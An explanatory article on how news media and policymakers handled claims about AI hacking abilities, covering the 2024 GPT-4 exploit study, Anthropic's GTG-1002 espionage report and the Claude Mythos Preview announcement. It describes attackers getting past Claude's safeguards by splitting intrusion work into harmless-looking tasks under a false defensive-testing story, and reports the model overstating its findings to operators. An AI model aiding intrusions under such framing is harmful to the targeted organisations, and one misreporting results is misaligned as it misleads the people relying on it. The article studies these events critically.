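# News coverage and policy follow-through on AI models' hacking abilities

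## How claims about AI hacking reach the public

Since 2024, AI companies, government testers and academic researchers have reported that some advanced AI models can find flaws in software and write code to attack them. The reports concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos Preview from the American company Anthropic. News outlets covered the reports widely, security researchers disputed some of them, and companies and governments promised to act.

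### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose hospitals bill patients with Ledgerline, an invented program. Every bill has a number, and the program never checks whether the person requesting a bill is the patient being billed. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break the software's security. A researcher writes a script that fetches other people's bills. Her script is an exploit, which is working code or a sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because another safeguard stands in the way or the flaw matters only under rare conditions.

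At this point the flaw is a zero-day, because the company doesn't know about it and has had zero days to repair it. People also use the word for a flaw that attackers are already using before a fix exists. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company instead of publishing or selling it, and agrees to keep quiet for ninety days while its engineers work on a repair. Security people call this coordinated disclosure. The company runs a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports, so its staff reproduce the problem and send her $5,000. The flaw also gets a CVE number, its public identifier in the international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, so that people discussing it know they mean the same flaw.

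On day sixty the company releases a patch, new code that adds the missing check. Each hospital remains exposed until it installs the patch, and it may want to test the patch first or may have lost track of which machines run Ledgerline. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and work out what was wrong, so the release increases the danger to hospitals that are slow to update.

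The number in a statement like "the model found 500 vulnerabilities" might refer to suspected flaws, flaws the software's makers confirmed, flaws with a working exploit, or flaws somebody has repaired, and these totals can differ widely. A model that finds flaws faster does not by itself help with confirming them, repairing them or installing the fixes, and much of that falls to people who have other work to do.

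### Who makes the claims

A developer is usually the first to know what its new model can do, because nobody else has the model yet. It has reasons to publicise a frightening demonstration, which advertises the product and can justify a restricted release, where only selected organisations get the model or its full hacking abilities. But the same announcement also attracts regulators' attention and may make customers hesitant to allow the model on their networks.

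The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for their governments. AISI has tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Neither body sells anything, but both need budgets and staff, which are easier to defend when the danger looks real. They also need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

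Security firms know the practical side of attack and defence better than most, but they also sell protection, so a bigger threat expands their market. Academics stand to gain citations, grants and influence. Reporters often turn to them for first-hand experience and technical understanding, as the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* points out. But academics can only test the models they can get access to. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme through which Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos, notes that external researchers did not receive the model and had to work with public ones. Critics who call a claim overblown also have something to gain, because a confident debunking spreads nearly as well as an alarming claim, and it can have just as little evidence behind it.

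These motives are easy to infer but hard to measure, and a claim isn't false just because its source has one. It is more useful to find out whether someone with a different interest has repeated the test on the same model.

### What studies of AI news found

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* puts the sample at 760 articles. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as academia. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and gave little attention to public action.

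Other research from that period had similar findings. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later essay by Nielsen, describes a Canadian study that found AI was covered mostly as business news, with very few critical voices, and a review of 30 published studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The essay also gives the opposing view of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documents an "AI panic" in which journalism emphasizes possible human extinction and obscures present harms such as discrimination.

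*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news leans heavily towards cautionary stories about AI, while journalism elsewhere balances caution with innovation and collaboration. The difference shrinks considerably once the analysis accounts for how negative North American AI news is in general. The contrast with China is sharper. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis that found almost no discussion of risk in state-aligned Chinese media.

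The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* presents work by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less plain hype than they had expected, but journalists repeatedly presented AI's impact as inevitable, with only its course still open, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães faults journalists for this, arguing that by treating AI as inevitable they ended up serving the interests of the large technology companies.

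His point helps reconcile the old results with the new, because the 2018 study measured where stories came from, while much of the later work measured their tone. An article can be gloomy throughout and still rely entirely on a company's account of its own product. A developer's warning about its model's hacking skills is the kind of announcement that produces such an article.

An outlet's politics also affects which AI dangers it emphasizes. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in six countries, and used a language model to sort the harms described in them. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, the category that includes hacking, while left-leaning ones gave most prominence to social, economic and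 environmental harm. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so it represents free news better than the press as a whole.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) covers 18,032 articles from 15 English-language outlets, published from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,631 that centred on language models, the systems behind chatbots, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, something that acts on its own account. Only 8.8% credited it with something like thought. Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly denied that it had agency. This wording matters in stories about hacking because readers will draw quite different conclusions from "The model broke into a network" and "testers gave the model a target, tools and many attempts, and one attempt succeeded", though both can describe the same event.

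None of these studies isolates news about AI and hacking, and the last three samples end in 2023 or 2024, before the largest stories. The studies are a reasonable basis for expectations about coverage in 2026, but they don't measure it.

### What attention does to policy

The standard account of how coverage shapes public priorities comes from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), which tested the idea that the press influences which issues people think about far more than what they think about them. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 Chapel Hill voters who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all the town's political news from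 the mass media. The emphasis the media gave each issue closely matched the voters' emphasis, with a correlation of 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw also checked whether people absorbed only the news about their own side. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, 18 of 24 comparisons showed a closer match with all the news than with news about the preferred candidate or party. Even so, the researchers wrote that the correlations did not prove that the media had set the agenda.

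Under agenda-setting theory, heavy coverage of AI hacking should lead voters, and perhaps politicians, to consider the subject more important, but the theory does not predict what they will then decide. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, studied the effect in seven European parliaments, using 97,634 parliamentary questions along with newspaper front pages and, for Denmark, radio news. The media influenced the questions more than the questions influenced the media, and opposition parties reacted more than governing parties did. But Vliegenthart and colleagues call parliamentary questions a symbolic activity with no direct consequence for policy, and they cite earlier Belgian research in which the media mattered less for substantial initiatives than for symbolic ones. We should therefore expect a burst of hearings and statements after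 an alarming headline, but treat it as weak evidence that a law will follow.

How long the interest lasts is the subject of a second theory. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to domestic problems moves through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage. The condition exists, often at its worst, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
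2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event wakes the public, and leaders promise that they can solve the problem soon.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a real solution would take a lot of money, and sacrifices from groups that benefit from things as they are.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened, others are bored, and a newer issue takes the space.
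5. The post-problem stage. The issue drifts out of view, with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes governments create at the height of public interest "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. He gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded early in the American "War on Poverty" and was still operating when he wrote, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have needed. On this theory the time to act is short, and a lasting response depends on someone creating a durable institution or programme before stage three begins.

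Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. Insecure software fits the first two criteria fairly well, because most people are not victims of a break-in at any given time and nearly everyone benefits from cheap programs that arrive quickly. The third is doubtful for AI hacking, since each new model can bring new drama and restart the cycle.

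Downs worked from his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used data on 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, coded by whether bodies were created, replaced or abolished. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the years before and after the peak could be compared, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards. The peak came in the same decade as the peak of public concern in seven of twelve areas, and in the following decade in four more. These findings support Downs on persistence, although much of the later activity consisted of replacing existing bodies. Because the data are grouped by decade, they cannot show whether a measure announced in April survives until December.

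### How to judge a response

Five questions apply to every promise or measure that followed a claim about AI hacking.

1. Was it binding? A law or an official order obliges somebody to do something. Under a pledge or a voluntary agreement, a company can stop when it likes.
2. Did it take effect? Bills die in committee, and legislators postpone the start dates of rules they have already passed.
3. Did it have staff or money? Peters and Hogwood chose to count organisations because they are "real": laws establish them, they employ people and they have budgets. They also warned that a government can shuffle its offices without changing what the offices do.
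4. Did it outlast the headlines? One can only answer this some months later, after the coverage has thinned out.
5. Has anyone measured its effect? For Ledgerline, that would mean finding out whether hospitals closed the flaw sooner than they otherwise would have. A count of the patches that the company released would not settle it.

The answers need not line up. A voluntary programme may fix a lot of software, and a binding law without inspectors may change nothing.

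News coverage did not necessarily cause a policy response that came after it. A minister who announces new rules a week after a front-page story may have been reading private briefings for a month, in which case the test result prompted both the story and the rules. Officials may also have drafted the measure a year earlier and waited for a good moment to publish it. Sometimes reporters cover a subject because a government has started to act on it. McCombs and Shaw could argue against this kind of reverse influence in their study because five of their nine media outlets were national and none of the others was based in Chapel Hill, so the town's voters could hardly have dictated the news. Reporters and officials in a capital city are not separated in this way. Better evidence of causation would be a dated draft of the measure, an official's account of what prompted the decision, or a comparison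 with a country where the same claim got little coverage.

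## Two early alarms, in 2024 and 2025

When a developer holds back an AI model, reporters often compare it with GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Phishing, which tricks people into revealing information such as passwords, was the only item on the list close to hacking.

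In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which later writers used to sum up the decision, does not appear there. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described amazement and concern in the press and a mostly negative reaction among academics who work on language. Some of them complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention.

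OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The first public version was 8% of the full model's size and the next about a quarter, MIT Technology Review reported. A half-size version followed in August, when OpenAI wrote that it would publish the full model within a few months unless malicious use or a research partner's findings changed its mind. OpenAI already knew of five other groups that had built their own copies of the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Synced (2019) dates the full release to 5 November.

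With that release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The harm it had feared did not show up in those nine months, but nobody can tell from this whether the delay helped or the danger was small to begin with.

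### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

In April 2024, a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign raised an alarm about AI models' ability to hack. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could attack real software without human help. The paper studied one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public but that a particular system has not yet patched. For example, a hospital has one if it still runs the old version of Ledgerline after the patch comes out.

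The team collected 15 such flaws, all in open-source software, so that they could set up working copies in a sealed test environment. Fourteen had CVE entries, and the other came from an academic paper on databases. Eight were officially rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after the cut-off date of GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

A program of only 91 lines turned GPT-4 into an agent, a model that uses software tools and acts in repeated steps. The agent could browse websites, search the web, type commands, edit files and run code, and was encouraged in its instructions to be creative and keep trying. In the main test it also received the CVE description, the short public account of the flaw.

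With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, in at least one of five attempts. On average, 40% of attempts succeeded. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%, though it identified the right flaw in five cases. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Nine other models with the same tools scored zero, as did ZAP and Metasploit, two free programs that security testers use. The comparison with those two programs favors GPT-4, because the team could not run them on several of the flaws. Fang and colleagues roughly estimated that an attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate, compared with $25 for an expert who takes half an hour at $50 an hour.

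Headlines about the GPT-4 study varied in how much of its result they kept. The Register reported that GPT-4 could exploit real vulnerabilities "by reading security advisories", according to *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, an article from the university's computing school, the Siebel School. That wording is accurate because it includes the condition on which the result depended. TechSpot's headline, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, was wrong because the flaws were public, though the article explained that GPT-4 needed the full CVE description. BGR credited TechSpot with spotting the study and ran the headline *GPT-4 can exploit security flaws on its own, study shows* (2024), which dropped "zero-day" but did not mention the CVE description. Its article opened by remarking that generative AI finds a new way to terrify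 us at least once a week. ITPro covered the same experiment under the headline *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*.

Security researcher Chris Rohlf responded to the coverage within days in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He pointed out that 15 flaws are a tiny sample when researchers report thousands every year, and that the need to reproduce each one had favoured easy cases. His main objection was that GPT-4 could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. In his view, GPT-4 had probably fetched and assembled other people's work, which made it a useful automation tool but did not show a new hacking ability. GPT-4 failed when he gave it only the CVE description of one flaw.

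Rohlf's own trial was a single manual test on one flaw, so it doesn't settle much. Running the full agent with the description but without web search would have decided the matter, but Fang and colleagues report no such run. Outsiders couldn't do it either, because the team had released neither its code nor its prompts. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, passed the critique on to Dailydave, a mailing list for security specialists. In a September interview for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024) that he saw language models as co-pilots for a human hacker, and he wondered whether the study really meant that no human had intervened.

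Rohlf was right that the study did not demonstrate original exploits. But an attacker doesn't need an original exploit to break into an unpatched hospital, so a cheap program that matches published exploits to unpatched machines is still a problem. His objection is stronger against the cost comparison, since a human expert with a ready-made exploit might not need the half hour.

The dispute is now out of date because later models went well beyond what either side was describing. In a follow-up paper, the researchers had teams of agents exploit real flaws that the agents didn't know about beforehand (abstract in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*). In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits on its own across 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Although this is a developer's own result, sceptics can no longer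 base their case on what GPT-4 could do in 2024.

The study led to more suggestions than action. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts, so they offered to share them only on request. Rohlf thought this secrecy hurt defenders by denying them information that attackers probably already had. Daniel Kang, a co-author, proposed a limited model for the public and a parallel one for authorised developers, according to the Siebel School article. The restricted releases of 2026 follow much the same idea. TechSpot reported that Kang also suggested security organisations publish less detail about flaws, although he doubted that this would work.

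### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal government already had a rule about such abilities when the Illinois study came out. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 nearly six months earlier, on 30 October 2023, so the study and its headlines cannot have caused it. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. This one based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of private industry for national defence.

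The duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly, general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the trained parameters and how those parameters were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order's definition listed automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as one example of a dangerous ability.

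Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it well below that, so the model behind the 2024 headlines was probably exempt. The order also did not require a company to report misuse, even if it caught a customer hacking with its model.

In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation, so the duty ended because of an election rather than any finding that models had become safer.

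The testing body survived. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to help carry out the order, and in June 2025 it renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new brief with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. That fits the pattern described by Downs and by Peters and Hogwood. A 2026 executive order again provided for testing frontier models, on voluntary terms.

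### The espionage campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, when no federal reporting duty was in force, Anthropic disclosed a case of real misuse. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

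The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, inside their own framework, which ran many agents at once. They got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The model scouted networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

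Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. It based the estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. The figure can't be a share of working time, because the human's part in the example above comes to only about 3 or 4%. It is also a poor measure of how much the attackers' judgement mattered, because a person who picks the victims, builds the system and approves each serious step makes most of the decisions even if they do little of the tactical work.

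Anthropic was the first to drop the qualification, and news outlets quickly followed. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", though it added that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. Fortune (2025) gave the figure as a share of the work in the attack. The headline of Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* kept only the upper end of the range, though it attributed the claim to Anthropic.

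Anthropic also misstated the attack's speed in its summary, putting it at thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate.

The model was also less reliable than the percentage suggests. Claude often overstated its findings to its operators, sometimes listing passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, an admission that a pure advertisement would leave out.

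### What the critics wanted to see

Many security researchers were unimpressed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the machines used, that other organisations can search for in their own records. The Stack quoted another consultant who made the same complaint and called the report 90% showing off and 10% value.

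Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, gave Ars Technica another reason to doubt the story. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated his remarks. Beaumont added that the attackers had invented nothing new. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported alarm and scepticism in equal measure.

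The complaint about missing evidence is the most serious of these. Anthropic's full report contains no indicators of compromise and gives no reason for omitting them. A company might withhold them to protect victims or a police investigation, but readers could not tell whether that applied here. The corrections of 14 November fixed the stated speed and added another link to the full report, but no technical evidence.

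The missing traces might have shown that somebody had broken into a network from a particular machine, but they would not have settled the argument over autonomy. Anthropic's own logs of the attackers' sessions recorded how much of the work a model had done and how much a person had. Only an outsider with access to those logs could have checked the 80 to 90% figure.

The two sides disagreed less about novelty than it seemed. Anthropic itself wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and that their own development work went into connecting these tools to the model. The attackers also used a false cover story and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks, which partly answers Tentler's doubt, although Anthropic published none of their prompts.

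Later evidence makes the general picture more believable but doesn't confirm the percentage. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on tests of AI models against a simulated company network. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. None finished it, and their activity tended to be fairly easy to detect. These results fit a campaign in which a model did a great deal of work, people stayed involved and most of the attempted break-ins failed.

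### A hearing, a catalogue entry and more reports

In Washington, the report set off an argument about motives before anyone had checked its contents. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by urgently calling for AI regulation. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the companies they are meant to control. Meta competed with Anthropic and had its own stake in how Congress regulated AI, so LeCun's remark deserves the same caution as Anthropic's report.

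The House Committee on Homeland Security asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. On 17 December 2025, 34 days after the report, two of its subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared for the company. The committee had discussed the espionage campaign in its invitation, which is better evidence of a link between the report and the hearing than the timing alone, though a hearing does not require anyone to act afterwards.

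Anthropic's own measures went further, though all of them were voluntary. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved the classifiers that automatically flag suspicious use. Outsiders can't tell from the report how well the improved classifiers work, because Anthropic published no before-and-after figures.

The campaign also has an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use to plan their defences. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, describes how the operators divided up the work and got past the safeguards. The entry is a lasting technical response, but it doesn't independently confirm the events. It lists the stages of the attack in the same order and almost the same words as Anthropic's report. By August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, were calling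 the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale, and their main source was also Anthropic.

Anthropic had promised to keep publishing such reports, and ten months later, in September 2026, it published another. It described campaigns by a hacktivist, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator (Anthropic, 2026). Each attacker had kept up attacks on multiple victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic added that an attack's sophistication was no longer a reliable clue to who was behind it.

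## The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its coverage

Anthropic's next major warning about hacking became public by accident. On 26 March 2026 the company admitted that it was testing an unannounced model, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) for Fortune. It had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic's blog software makes uploaded files public unless someone changes a setting, and the company blamed "human error".

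In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software first. It also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, which is a second possible reason for holding it back.

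Anthropic played the files down as "early drafts" in a statement to Fortune (2026). But the post already had headings and a publication date, and the copies that surfaced online differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The same data store held plans for a two-day retreat at an English manor, where the heads of large European companies could try unreleased Claude abilities. Five days later, Anthropic also accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, which Nolan covered in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

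Investors sold shares in security companies in response to the first leak. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%, according to the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown. The bank Berenberg objected that the model's reported abilities were not new in principle. A fund manager quoted by Maliarenko wondered why a real hacking threat should hurt the companies best placed to fight it. On 7 April, when Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners, CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and Palo Alto Networks' nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*.

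These share prices are poor evidence of what the model could do. Security shares had also fallen in February, after Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for flaws so that programmers can fix them. Investors seem to have worried that AI companies would take business from security firms, and they could have worried about that whether or not Mythos was dangerous.

### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

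Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in two main documents. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), written for a general audience, introduced a programme of that name under which selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a long post by the company's own testers, presented the technical evidence.

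The most repeated claim appeared in three versions:

- Near the top of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".
- Further down the same page, Anthropic had used it to identify thousands of zero-days, often critical ones, "in every major operating system and every major web browser" and in other important software.
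- In the technical post, Mythos could find and then exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so".

The first version would be true if each system and browser had a single serious flaw and all the others were in less important programs. Readers could easily take the second to mean thousands of flaws in the systems and browsers themselves. The third makes the much stronger claim that there were working attacks, and readers could not check the word "every". The post's appendix lists only two exploit chains for web browsers, both in coded form.

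The figure of 181 came from an experiment on Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the browser that runs websites' code, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched them. Anthropic then asked both Opus 4.6 and Mythos to turn the flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more. These numbers count attempts, not distinct flaws.

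According to a footnote, the test program imitated part of Firefox but left out the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a misbehaving web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have to get through the sandbox too, so the figure of 181 is a weaker measure of danger. But the omission doesn't show that Mythos was unable to defeat a sandbox. Carlini and colleagues separately reported that it had combined four flaws in an unnamed browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

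Anthropic also described three old or serious flaws that the software's makers had since patched. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that uncovered it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will work.

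The second flaw had been in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. The announcement did not mention the flaw's severity, but the technical post said that it was "not a critical severity vulnerability" and that the team thought it would be hard to exploit. The third example, a chain of flaws in Linux, gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

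Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. Anthropic's claim to have thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the pattern held, they had over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But they wrote that they sent the most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

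To make up for the secrecy, Anthropic published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document. It promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone could then confirm that Anthropic had held the same document in April. Carlini and colleagues conceded that until the release, a hash proves nothing about the document's contents, and that the file could even be empty.

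Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but it hoped to release models of the same class widely once it had developed better safeguards. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

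### What the headlines kept and lost

On launch day, two reports kept the limits of Anthropic's claim about operating systems. The Verge quoted the first version of the claim in its headline, *A new Anthropic model found security problems ‘in every major operating system and web browser’* (Field, 2026), without attaching a number to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, kept the words "including some in". Windows Report's *Anthropic Unveils Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview* omitted those words and reported that Mythos had found thousands of severe zero-days "across all major operating systems and web browsers".

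Anthropic's second version could easily be read the same way, so careless reporters were not solely to blame. On its product page, Anthropic went further and said the thousands of zero-days were "across critical infrastructure". The company had blurred its figures in much the same way in its November summary of the GTG-1002 campaign.

Coverage of the Firefox result left out more. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reported a score "90x better" than the previous model's but didn't mention that the test ran without Firefox's sandbox. The ratio is correct (181 to 2), but it comes from one test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Schneier and David Lie made similar mistakes in their sceptical essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They credited Mythos with 181 "usable attacks" on flaws "it found", but Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and the attacks would not have worked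 on a normal copy of Firefox without a way past the sandbox. They also repeated the loose version of the operating-system claim, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

Some coverage also distorted the decision not to release the model. The San Juan Daily Star ran Thomas Friedman's *New York Times* column about it as *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (Friedman, 2026). The Nightly, an Australian site, gave the same column the headline *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it could be catastrophic* (Friedman, 2026). Someone who read only the second headline would think the public could already use the model.

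### From alarm to doubt

Friedman interrupted his commentary on the war with Iran to tell readers that "superintelligent" AI was arriving faster than expected, at least in this area. He imagined children taking down the power grid after school, and he urged the United States and China to cooperate, as they had reason to over nuclear weapons. "This is not a publicity stunt," he wrote, citing technology companies' private discussions of the model with the Trump administration. Those talks make it likely that people in the industry took the danger seriously, but they don't show that Mythos could do what Friedman feared. He relied on Anthropic's statement and on Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, for that claim.

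One headline in infojubjub's *AI News about mythos* reported that Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and leading bank executives had met to discuss the model. Such a meeting makes claims about the model look more credible to readers, even if the officials called it because they didn't yet know how much to believe.

A day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had run its Firefox test without the sandbox, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he still thought the demonstration proved the need for better regulation and better technical defences.

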